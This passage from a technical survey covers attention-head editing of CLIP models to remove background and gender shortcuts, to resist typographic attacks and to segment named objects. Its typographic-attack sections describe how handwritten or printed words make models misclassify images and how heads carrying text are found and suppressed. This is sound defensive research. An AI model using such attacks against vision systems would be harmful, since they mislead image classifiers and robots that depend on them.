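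| LTC | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |
| LTC, predicted backgrounds | 61.8 / 72.0 | 75.5 / 84.0 | 73.7 / 77.4 |
| Contrastive adapter (trained) | 83.2 / 86.9 | 83.7 / 89.3 | 87.5 / 91.3 |
| JTT (trained) | 72.3 / 87.2 | 81.6 / 90.9 | 85.7 / 91.4 |
| JTT, then LTC | 86.4 / 91.2 | 89.6 / 92.6 | 89.1 / 92.8 |

LTC has the best worst-group accuracy of the training-free methods on every model, with a lead over the best competitor that ranges from 1.3 points on ViT-L/14 to 10.6 on ViT-H/14. But it also uses more information than the others. The first recipe and Roboshot use no group labels, and Ortho-Cali requires only that the user specify the shortcut, while LTC needs images with known classes and backgrounds to find its heads. Yeo and colleagues call these images a validation set, but there are 4,795 of them, the same number as in the Waterbirds training set, and LTC relies on the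 240 whose backgrounds don't match their class.

The fairer comparison is the row with predicted backgrounds, where CLIP classifies each background as water or land. LTC does slightly better with these predicted labels than with the true ones on the two larger models, but on ViT-B/16 it loses 11.5 points and falls behind Ortho-Cali.

Trained methods still do better. A contrastive adapter, a small network trained on top of CLIP's vectors, beats LTC by 9 to 16 points. JTT trains a classifier on the same vectors and counts each mismatched image about 100 times. Adding LTC after JTT raised ViT-L/14 from 81.6% to 89.6%, so the trained classifier evidently still relied on the heads that LTC edits.

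The re-run of the first recipe reached 61.8% on ViT-L/14, compared with 72.9% in the 2023 paper. The unaltered model also scored lower, at 44.5% instead of 47.7%, so the prompts or some other detail of the set-up probably changed. That explains only part of the gap, since the gain over the unaltered model also fell, from 25.2 to 17.3 points. Someone has to decide which lists of texts describe a location, and a different choice of heads could easily lower the score by several points. On the other two models, the gains were close to the original ones, at 12.6 points compared with 11.9 on ViT-B/16 and 8.4 compared with 6.1 on ViT-H/14.

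Both versions of the LTC paper report in their abstracts a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy compared with methods that need no training. The preprint's table supports this only on a generous reading. Worst-group accuracy is 47%, 68% and 42% higher than in the unaltered models, an average relative gain of 52%. The only gain above 50 percentage points is over Ortho-Cali on ViT-H/14, where Ortho-Cali does far worse than no edit. Compared with the best training-free competitor on each model, the relative gain is between 2% and 17%.

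### Most of the gain comes from strengthening

Yeo and colleagues also applied the two halves of LTC separately. These are the worst-group accuracies.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablate spurious heads | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthen class heads | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
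| Strengthen the whole vector | 45.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 |

On ViT-L/14, ablation alone gains 7.3 points and strengthening the class heads alone gains 28.4. After strengthening, ablation adds only 1.7 points on ViT-L/14 and 1.6 on ViT-H/14, but 6.0 on ViT-B/16. So on the larger models, LTC works mostly by increasing the bird's influence on the prediction rather than by removing the background.

LTC is not clearly better than reading the texts by hand for choosing which heads to remove. With ablation alone, it does about as well as the re-run of the first recipe on ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, but 10 points worse on ViT-L/14, where it removes a single head. Its main advantage is that it also finds the heads worth strengthening.

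The last row of the table is the best evidence that location matters. The method in that row uses the same text directions as the one that strengthens class heads, but applies them to the whole image vector. It doesn't help two of the models and barely helps the third. The whole vector's component along "waterbird" includes the water's contribution, so doubling the component also doubles the error caused by the water. In heads that respond mainly to the bird, that component comes mostly from the bird.

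The results depend on the text descriptions used. Across three sets of descriptions, LTC averaged 73.6% on ViT-B/16 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but 66.7% on ViT-H/14 with a standard deviation of 5.5. Roboshot averaged 59.5% on ViT-H/14 with a standard deviation of 6.2. LTC's 71.3% on ViT-H/14 in the main table therefore reflects a fairly favorable set of descriptions, and its lead over Roboshot on that model is less certain than it looks.

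### Neutralising the background in the picture

*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) edits the image's background instead of looking for the attention heads that encode it. It first finds the bird with Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text prompt, and outlines it with SAM, a segmentation model. It then alters everything outside the outline until the background's CLIP similarity scores with "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" are within 0.001 of each other. Finally, it puts the bird back and classifies the image as usual.

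LTC raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 26.3 points on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, from 45.3% to 71.6%, and by 30.1 points on the OpenCLIP model of the same size. The smaller models gained less and lost average accuracy. On ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, while average accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.8%.

Wu and Cai also tried simpler edits on ViT-L/14. Keeping only the bird gave a worst-group accuracy of 56.5%, and repainting the background at random gave 64.3%. The model still fails on nearly half of its worst group when there is no background to mislead it. Some of those birds may be hard for CLIP to classify, or a bird cut out of its surroundings may look odd enough to cause new errors. Either way, the background doesn't account for all of the missing worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and an edit to the heads that completely removed the background's influence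 might still leave a low score.

SegDebias doesn't need group labels or a description of the shortcut, but someone has to specify which object is relevant. It also needs two extra models and a separate optimisation for each picture, which takes under 70 milliseconds on average. *Think Twice* (Lu, Pan and Wang, 2025) avoids the extra models by using CLIP itself to locate the object, then classifies only that part of the picture.

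Both methods depend on the shortcut lying outside the object. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) compares how strongly individual patches match the text. Background patches match more strongly than the bird in all four Waterbirds groups, but the reverse is true in CelebA, where object patches match more strongly. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Wu and Cai could still treat the hair as the object and neutralise the face, which raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 81.6%. In a photograph of a doctor, the face and body are part of what the model has to classify, so there is no obvious region to neutralise. Editing attention heads would therefore be preferable for removing a gender shortcut.

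### Gender and occupation

*GenderBias-VL* (2024) supplies pictures for testing this. It contains AI-generated pictures of people in 177 occupations, each with a counterpart of the other gender. It also pairs each occupation with similar ones that employ mostly the other gender, such as pilot and flight attendant. The dataset was designed for models that answer questions about pictures, but Yeo and colleagues used it to test CLIP. They located attention heads using 25 of the occupations and measured the results on the other 152.

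They measure bias as the difference in accuracy between images of men and images of women in the same occupation, averaged over occupations, so lower is better. In the table, the first number is for the ten occupations on which the unaltered model was most biased, and the second is for all 152.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
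| First recipe, re-run | 42.2 / 11.0 | 42.7 / 10.2 | 57.8 / 12.7 |
| Roboshot | 65.2 / 18.3 | 52.6 / 14.0 | 65.1 / 16.4 |
| Ortho-Cali | 36.2 / 10.2 | 29.7 / 9.2 | 32.5 / 9.4 |
| LTC, ablation only | 43.9 / 10.9 | 43.7 / 10.7 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
| LTC | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |
| LTC on random heads | 30.5 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 14.6 | 33.4 / 15.0 |

The most striking result is the fall in the gender gap from 74.0 to 10.0 on ViT-B/16's ten worst occupations. But editing random heads reduced the gap to 30.5, further than ablating the heads that LTC had identified as spurious. These ten occupations were chosen because the unaltered model had its largest gaps there, so almost any change to the model will tend to shrink those gaps. Accuracy that falls for both genders also narrows the gap, and the table doesn't include accuracy.

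The averages over all occupations are more reliable. Random edits left them about the same or slightly higher on the two larger models, while LTC lowered them on all three models by 24% to 42%. Ortho-Cali did slightly better than LTC on ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, so the advantage of editing individual heads is less clear for gender than for backgrounds.

LTC did better at retrieval, where the model ranks pictures for a given occupation. Yeo and colleagues used MaxSkew to measure gender imbalance in the top ten pictures. On ViT-L/14, MaxSkew fell from 27.1 to 21.4 with LTC and to 25.8 with Ortho-Cali.

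Roboshot made the overall bias worse on every model. It depends on a language model to identify the misleading differences, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that safety training stops the language model from identifying gender as one. LTC doesn't have that problem, and group labels are easy to get here because all three CLIP models classify the gender of the people in the pictures with 99% accuracy.

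*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (CVPR 2025) found that whole-vector methods often make CLIP much worse at matching images with texts. It attributes this to removing unequal amounts of bias from the image and text vectors.

### An audit of 42 professions

With the generated pictures in GenderBias-VL, researchers can compare men and women in otherwise similar scenes. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* instead uses 25,416 real photographs from FACET, a benchmark that records the occupation, gender and age group of the people shown. Yasser and colleagues kept 42 professions and looked for the attention heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 that carry information about gender and age.

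For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contributions over all photographs of that profession. They compared this average with a text vector for the profession and with text vectors for male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older people. They flagged a head as suspect if its average matched one of these groups clearly better than the next-best group and was at least somewhat related to the profession. They also added the demographic and occupation texts to TextSpan's pool, so that TextSpan chose between texts like "a photo of a woman" and thousands of ordinary descriptions when explaining a head's output.

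After correcting for the number of tests, the unaltered model's predictions differed significantly by gender in 19 of the 42 professions and by age in 7. The model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors. It correctly labelled only 13.4% of the female doctors.

Ablating the four suspected gender heads lowered overall gender bias by only 5%, though the effect on some professions was much larger. The ablation also raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy slightly, to 64.16% on average.

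| Heads ablated | Female doctors called doctors | Female doctors called nurses | Male doctors called doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% |
| L23H4 only | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% |

The model now recognises 53 of the 179 female doctors, up from 24, and L23H4, a head in the last layer, accounts for most of the improvement. The new answers are mostly correct, as one would expect if the head had been adding gender to the decision. Random damage would have scattered the predictions over many professions. The same head accounts for about 90% of the effect among craftspeople, where the model's recognition rate rose from 31.6% to 41.1% for women and fell from 41.5% to 38.6% for men.

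Results for nurses got worse by 5.4 points. The unaltered model had recognised many nurses partly because they were women, and for the same reason it labelled most female doctors as nurses. Without that cue, it mislabels fewer female doctors but misses more nurses. Of the 19 professions with significant gender bias, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. Yasser and colleagues recommend ablation for diagnosing bias rather than removing it, because it can push predictions towards another group instead of making them neutral. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions*, presented in 2026 at ECIR, a conference on information retrieval, reports more positive results. It identifies heads that encode demographic information and either sets their outputs at the class token to zero or replaces them with fixed demographic prototypes. According to its abstract, this significantly reduces gender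 and ethnicity bias without a loss of performance.

Age proved harder to locate. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and ablating the three suspected age heads did not change the figure for older guards. There were only 29 older guards, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Age may be spread over many heads, or comparing heads with phrases such as "elderly" and "youthful face" may be a poor way to find it.

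L23H4 is on both lists of suspected heads. Removing it reduces gender bias among doctors more than removing any other head, but slightly increases age bias among guards, from a Cramér's V of 0.238 to 0.252. Anyone who ablates a head to reduce gender bias should therefore measure bias on other attributes too.

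## Stopping written words from overriding the image

If someone writes "Goose" on a picture of a cat, a CLIP model may classify the cat as a goose. Web captions often repeat words in the picture, so contrastive training rewards recognising text as well as objects, and the image vector carries both. In the best-known example from Goh and colleagues' 2021 work on multimodal neurons, CLIP recognised an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Researchers call this a typographic attack, although an ordinary label or sign could cause the same error by accident.

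*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often written words override the image. The team took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made a clean version of each by painting over the word. They then had 99 CLIP-style models choose between the object's name and the written word. The handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

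The training data make a large difference. A ViT-B/16 trained on an unfiltered pool of web data scored 88.7% on the pictures with notes. Another scored 71.2% after training on only the image-caption pairs from that pool that an existing CLIP model rated as well matched. A likely reason is that a picture with its caption written on it gets a high CLIP score, so the filter keeps such pictures. The problem also matters outside classification. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses stickers to test the attack on household robots.

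### Why text is easier to locate than background

An experimenter who adds a written word to an image knows which patches show it, can compare the result with the unaltered image, and knows the likely wrong answer in advance. A photograph of a waterbird on a pond has no matching version without the pond, and separating the bird from the water requires an outline of the bird. Removing the word's influence should also reduce accuracy less than removing the habitat's, because a randomly chosen word carries no information about the object, whereas a bird's habitat is real evidence of its species.

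Printed words are easy to add to thousands of pictures, and they are a fair substitute for handwriting. Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the handwriting in their photographs with a standard font. For models that did well on the clean pictures, the handwritten and printed versions had the same outcome about 85% of the time. In most other cases, only the printed word fooled the model, so printed text is the somewhat stronger attack.

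Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used pairs of clean and altered pictures to edit a CLIP ViT-B/16. They treated each row of the model's weight matrices as a component, which gave 82,944 components. For each picture, their method sets a random few per cent of the components to zero and records the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. After many repetitions, it fits a linear regression:

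margin ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ kᵢ

Here kᵢ is 1 if component i was kept and 0 if it was removed, so wᵢ estimates how much the component helps on that picture. The next step subtracts the average wᵢ on pictures without text from the average on the same pictures with text, then divides the difference by its standard error. The components with the most negative results do harm mainly when text is present.

Setting 300 of these components to zero raised accuracy on new pictures with printed words from 51% to 89%, and on pictures with real notes from 54% to 86%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 95% and did not fall. The search needed at most 25 pairs of pictures, but a great many runs of the model for each picture. For a ViT of the same size trained on ImageNet, Shah and colleagues used 200,000 random ablations per picture. The search also produces only a list of weight rows, which doesn't explain how the written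 word reaches the output.

### Heads that attend to text

TextSpan had already found heads that respond to letters. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for all the heads that carry text to the class token. They trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, some to predict the object and some to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low until the second half of the network, then rose sharply to over 99% at the last layer. Attention blocks raised accuracy for the word and MLP blocks tended to lower it, so they searched only the attention heads.

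Their Typographic Attention Score is the share of a head's attention to the picture that falls on text. With αⱼ as the class token's attention weight on patch j, the score for one picture is

T = Σ αⱼ over text patches / Σ αⱼ over all patches

They added it up over 10,000 photographs with a word printed across the bottom two rows of patches. In ViT-B/16, which has 14 rows, a head that attended evenly would average one seventh. Dyslexify then chooses heads as follows:

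1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Remove the next head on the list, together with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on pictures with and without text.
3. If accuracy on pictures with text hasn't improved, put the head back and go on to the next. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
4. If it has improved, keep the head out, unless accuracy on clean pictures is now a full percentage point or more below the original model's. In that case, stop.

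This selects 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B/16 and 29 of the 384 in ViT-L/14. (The paper gives ViT-L/14 only 288 heads, as if each layer had 12 instead of 16.)

As with the chest X-rays, the score is imperfect because a head can attend to a patch without passing on what the patch shows. The text was always at the bottom, so a head that favours the bottom of any picture would also score well. Step 3 should catch most such heads, but it requires labelled pictures and a separate test for every candidate. On one H200 GPU, the search took about an hour for ViT-B/16 and six and a half hours for ViT-L/14.

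### The Text Attribution Score

In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, replaced this score with one that also considers what the head takes from each patch. Write vⱼ for the vector that the head takes from token j, and u for some direction in the head's output. The head's output along u is F = Σⱼ αⱼ ⟨vⱼ, u⟩. If the head attended slightly more to token j, F would change at the rate

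∂F/∂sⱼ = αⱼ (⟨vⱼ, u⟩ − F)

where sⱼ is the raw attention score before the softmax turns it into a weight. The rate is positive if token j supplies more of u than the head currently gets on average. The Text Attribution Score (TAS) sets negative rates to zero and averages over the text patches M:

TAS(M) = (1/|M|) Σ max(0, ∂F/∂sⱼ), summed over j in M

The normalised version compares this with the same average over the remaining patches M′:

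nTAS = TAS(M) / (TAS(M) + TAS(M′))

It equals 1 if only text patches drive the output along u, and 0 if only the rest of the picture does.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to one text patch, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two patches of a cat. Dyslexify's score is 0.5 whatever the patches contain, but nTAS depends on the direction.

| Direction | ⟨vⱼ, u⟩ for text, cat, cat | F | Rates of change | nTAS |
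|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 1 | 1.2 | 0.40, −0.36, −0.04 | 1 |
| B | 0, 2, 1 | 0.8 | −0.40, 0.36, 0.04 | 0 |

Along direction B, the head's output comes from the cat even though half its attention is on the text.

The July method draws the directions at random, 16 for each dimension of the head's output, and averages their scores. It then marks the heads that score well above the average for their layer. The search needs 1,280 pictures with added text and takes 8 to 46 seconds per model on an A100 GPU.

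### A sparse dictionary for each head

In November, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, learned the directions instead. Their network is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each head's output x₁, x₂ and so on passes through its own encoder, and a shared decoder D predicts the output o of the whole attention block:

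z = TopK(W₁x₁, W₂x₂, …), o ≈ D z

(The constant terms are left out.) Only the 128 largest entries of z stay active. Each encoder takes input from only one head, so every feature belongs to a single head. Liu and colleagues trained these dictionaries only for the last fifth of each model's layers, using ImageNet pictures. That range excludes the ViT-B/16 head with the highest Typographic Attention Score, which is in layer 6.

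With the dictionary, one can score heads without adding any text to the pictures. The Clarity Score of a feature is the average similarity between the N pictures that activate it, where eᵢ is CLIP's image vector for picture i:

CS = (1 / N(N−1)) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

A feature for mallards activates on pictures that resemble each other, while a feature for printed text activates on product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little in common besides the text, so the text feature's score is low. Liu and colleagues average the scores of each head's features and mark the head as lexical, meaning that it carries written words, if that average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer.

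The formula is not specific to text, and a feature for a colour or a number of objects could also activate on dissimilar pictures. The threshold is relative, so it will usually pick some head in every layer, whether or not the layer handles text. Liu and colleagues therefore suppressed heads one at a time and measured how much accuracy recovered on pictures with misleading words. The Clarity ranking had a rank correlation with this recovery of 0.71 on ViT-B/16 and 0.40 on ViT-H/14, compared with 0.57 and 0.35 for the Text Attribution Score. Clarity is therefore a useful guide, but it leaves much of the ordering unexplained on the larger model.

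When every picture used for scoring had one of five words written on it, the correlation fell to 0.17 on ViT-B/16 and to zero on ViT-H/14. CLIP's vectors include the written word, so different pictures with the same word on them get similar vectors. Computing the similarities with DINOv2, which was not trained on captions, raised the correlations to 0.59 and 0.28, respectively.

The Text Attribution Score ranked heads nearly the same way for scrambled letters as for real words, so the heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. On ViT-B/16, replacing the text with a blank or solid border gave a ranking that predicted recovery about as well (0.55), so in that model the score may partly pick out heads that attend to borders.

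The Text Attribution Score doesn't need the dictionary. A joint dictionary, trained on all heads together, did as well, and the July method's random directions gave similar gains. Ranking heads by their gradients, with no dictionary, predicted recovery better on both models (0.65 and 0.40). The separate encoders matter for the Clarity Score, whose correlation dropped from 0.71 to 0.49 on one model and from 0.40 to 0.12 on the other with the joint dictionary.

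### Moving attention to the class token

Dyslexify sets the chosen heads' contributions to the class token to zero. Liu and colleagues instead shift the heads' attention away from the picture, as Hufe and colleagues had done in an experiment. The class token's attention to itself becomes λ, and its attention to each patch j shrinks in proportion:

new αⱼ = αⱼ (1 − λ) / Σ αₖ, summed over all patches k

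With λ = 1, the setting Liu and colleagues use, the head passes no information from the patches to the class token. The patch tokens still exchange it among themselves, and later layers use the changed class token. Hufe and colleagues varied λ in Dyslexify's heads and found that raising it weakened the attacks steadily, while lowering it strengthened them. This is better evidence that the heads carry information about the written words than a single ablation would give, because the effect works in both directions.

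### Results on five models

The November paper tests five OpenCLIP models on four sets of pictures with misleading words. RTA-100 has 1,000 pictures, mostly from existing image collections. Disentangling and PAINT are smaller sets of pictures showing everyday objects with sticky notes. For ImageNet-100-Text-D, an image-editing model added words to 5,000 photographs in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the edit, with heads chosen by Clarity Score.

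| Model | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.4 → 66.1 | 46.2 → 86.2 | 59.1 → 67.3 | 54.6 → 73.2 | 74.8 → 74.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6 → 66.2 | 46.2 → 70.0 | 60.9 → 67.3 | 58.2 → 72.8 | 79.9 → 79.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4 → 75.2 | 39.4 → 86.2 | 50.9 → 76.4 | 56.6 → 79.9 | 83.8 → 83.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.2 → 67.2 | 53.8 → 86.2 | 54.5 → 72.7 | 56.9 → 75.4 | 83.8 → 83.0 |
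| ViT-bigG/14 | 60.9 → 74.7 | 42.5 → 83.1 | 50.0 → 70.9 | 62.4 → 75.2 | 85.4 → 82.1 |

The "up to 46.9%" in the abstract is the gain in percentage points for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, where its accuracy more than doubled. The "up to 1%" loss on clean pictures is an average over the five models, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points. PAINT has only 110 pictures, so ViT-L/14's gain of 6.4 points there could be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 15.5).

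For comparison, Liu and colleagues also suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each the same size as the chosen set. On average, this changed accuracy on pictures with added text by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. On pictures with added text, suppressing the chosen heads improved accuracy more than suppressing even the best random set on every model, but on ViT-bigG/14 the gains were nearly equal, at 12.8 and 12.6 points. For that model, the better argument for the Clarity Score is that suppressing the chosen heads reduced accuracy on clean pictures less than suppressing random ones did.

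The next table compares methods by their averages over the five models. Defense-Prefix, from 2023, learns an extra token for the text prompts and leaves the image encoder unchanged. "Gated" versions suppress a head only when its output is unusually large.

| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
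| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, re-run | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, published | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text Attribution Score, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

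Dyslexify's published scores come from a search that used more labelled data than the re-run did. Compared with those published scores, the newer methods are clearly ahead only on Disentangling, and Dyslexify is slightly ahead on PAINT. On RTA-100, Dyslexify did better than the Clarity method on the two smaller models and worse on the three larger ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention weights become a noisier guide as models get deeper.

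The November paper's lead on Disentangling is probably larger than reported. The percentages show that the paper scored its own methods on 160 pictures, while the scores for Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix come from 180. The extra 20 probably show the same objects without a misleading word, since combining the set's 20 objects with 8 words gives 160 pictures, and the unaltered models classify nearly all of the extra ones correctly. Leaving them out would lower Dyslexify's average by up to five points.

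### Suppressing a head only when it responds

Most pictures contain no misleading text, so suppressing the heads every time lowers accuracy without any benefit. Hufe and colleagues found that the ViT-B/16 head with the highest Typographic Attention Score attends more to the image patches when text is present, and mostly to the class token otherwise. Many of the unaltered pictures with high patch attention contained watermarks or copyright tags.

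The gated version in the November paper uses a similar signal. It measures the length φ of the vector that a head adds to the class token, and compares it with the head's mean μ and standard deviation σ on pictures without text. The head is suppressed only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

Gating reduces the Clarity method's average accuracy loss on clean pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and the loss on ViT-bigG/14 from 3.3 to 0.4. But average accuracy on Disentangling falls from 82.4% to 76.8%, and the largest gain, 46.9 points on ViT-H/14, shrinks to 38.1. When the Text Attribution Score is used to choose heads, the loss on clean pictures is already small, so gating reduces it only slightly. Gating also weakens the Clarity method's advantage of needing no labels, because Liu and colleagues chose θ by measuring accuracy on labelled pictures with added words.

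### What the edit costs when the text matters

A model that ignores written words can't use them to identify products by their packaging or shops by their signs. Hufe and colleagues tested this with IIIT5K, a set of pictures of words, by having the models pick the right word from a short list. They also tried a simple alternative to editing heads, which is to blur the words that a text detector finds in each picture. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words, and the last gives word recognition before and after Dyslexify.

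| Model | Unaltered | Dyslexify | Text blurred | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Dyslexify roughly halves word recognition in the two smaller models and lowers it by 12 to 20 points in the others. Every model can still recognise some words, so other components must also carry information about them. Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss of word recognition for their methods. Their gate wouldn't prevent that loss, because it responds to text in general and can't tell misleading words from useful ones.

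Blurring protects every model better than Dyslexify and changes accuracy on clean pictures by less than 0.3 points. But it requires running a text detector on each picture, while Dyslexify adds no work once the heads are known. If the extra time is acceptable, blurring is the better choice for classification. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) edits the classifier without finding heads, using the scaled difference between a vector computed from pictures with text and one computed from clean pictures. After the edit, accuracy on pictures with text matched or exceeded accuracy on clean ones on average.

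Editing attention heads makes the most sense where text should never influence the answer. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, printed labels lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. On HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses, Dyslexify recovered only 5 of the 16 percentage points lost.

The protection is also limited to models that use the class token. Systems that answer questions about pictures usually pass all the patch tokens to a language model, and these tokens still contain the text. Liu and colleagues set the lexical heads' outputs to zero at every token in three families of such systems. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose by about one to three points for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and hardly changed for InternVL3.5. In Gemma 3 12B, zeroing random heads from the same layers worked about as well, except on the hardest questions.

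## Segmenting one named object

Comparing each patch's contribution to the image vector with the text "An image of a duck" gives a map of the patches that raise the score for "duck". A threshold turns this map into a rough outline of the duck. The model needs no training on outlines.

Segmenting one named object is the simplest form of segmentation. Given a picture and the name of an object in it, the program marks each pixel as foreground (the object) or background. It handles one name at a time and doesn't have to detect which objects are present. Labeling each pixel with one of many class names is harder and has its own methods.

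Comparing the text with each patch token's final state, instead of with the patches' contributions, works badly because CLIP's training never compared patch tokens with captions. *TraceCLIP* tested both options on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects. In ViT-B/16, the patch that best matched an object's name lay inside the object's box 65.7% of the time using last-layer contributions, but only 19.9% of the time using final states. The final states matched the name slightly better outside the box than inside it.

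### ImageNet-Segmentation

The usual benchmark is ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 ImageNet photographs from 445 categories, with the object outlined in each. Researchers report three measures:

- **Pixel accuracy** is the share of pixels marked correctly. It can be high for a useless mask, because calling everything background is mostly right when the object is small.
- **mIoU** (mean intersection over union) divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their combined area. It does this for the foreground and the background, then averages the two.
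- **mAP** (mean average precision) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is high if the heatmap gives the object's pixels higher values than the rest.

Labelling each pixel by coin toss would give an accuracy of 50% and, if the object fills half the picture, an mIoU of 33%, so mIoU scores in the thirties are close to chance.

### Masks from attention heads

In the 2023 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues made masks from the token contributions c(i,l,h) as follows:

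1. For each patch i, add up its contributions over all layers and heads. Call the sum cᵢ.
2. Take the dot product of cᵢ with the text vector t of the class name.
3. Repeat step 2 for every ImageNet class, average the resulting heatmaps, and subtract this average.
4. Mark the patches above a threshold as foreground.

Because dot products are linear, step 3 amounts to subtracting the average text vector t̄ from t:

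⟨cᵢ, t⟩ − ⟨cᵢ, t̄⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, t − t̄⟩

The heatmap then shows how much more strongly each patch matches "duck" than it matches an average class. Patches that match every class name therefore get lower values.

Suppose a picture has four patches and the model has two heads. The numbers are dot products with the text.

| Patch | Head A | Head B | Sum | Average over classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
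| Duck's bill | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Duck's body | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Water | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

If the threshold is the mean of the map, the sums alone would mark the bill and the water, which are above the threshold of 0.55. After the subtraction, the threshold is 0.25 and only the bill is above it, so the mask excludes the water but also misses the duck's body.

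Three of the four patches are right, so accuracy is 75%. The foreground IoU is 1/2 and the background IoU is 2/3, which gives an mIoU of 58%. The average precision is 100%, because both duck patches rank above the water and the sky. A threshold of 0.15 would have produced a perfect mask, so mIoU depends partly on the choice of threshold.

On the benchmark, this recipe reached an mIoU of 54.50%. The best earlier explanation method in the comparison, which Hila Chefer and colleagues published in 2021, reached 47.47%. The recipe also scored higher on accuracy (75.21% versus 69.21%) and mAP (81.61% versus 78.29%).

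### Masks from neurons

The following year, Gandelsman and colleagues made masks from MLP neurons in ViT-B/32. Each neuron already had a direction r in the space shared with text, taken from its second-order effects. The new recipe uses this direction only to choose neurons:

1. Among the neurons in layers 8 to 10, take the 200 with the largest absolute dot product between r and the text vector of the class name.
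2. Record how strongly each of them fires on each patch, and average the 200 maps.
3. Rescale the average so that it runs from 0 to 1.
4. Mark everything above 0.5 as foreground.

Take the same four patches, and suppose that three neurons match "duck" with strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Keeping the best two gives this result:

| Patch | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
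| Duck's bill | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Duck's body | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

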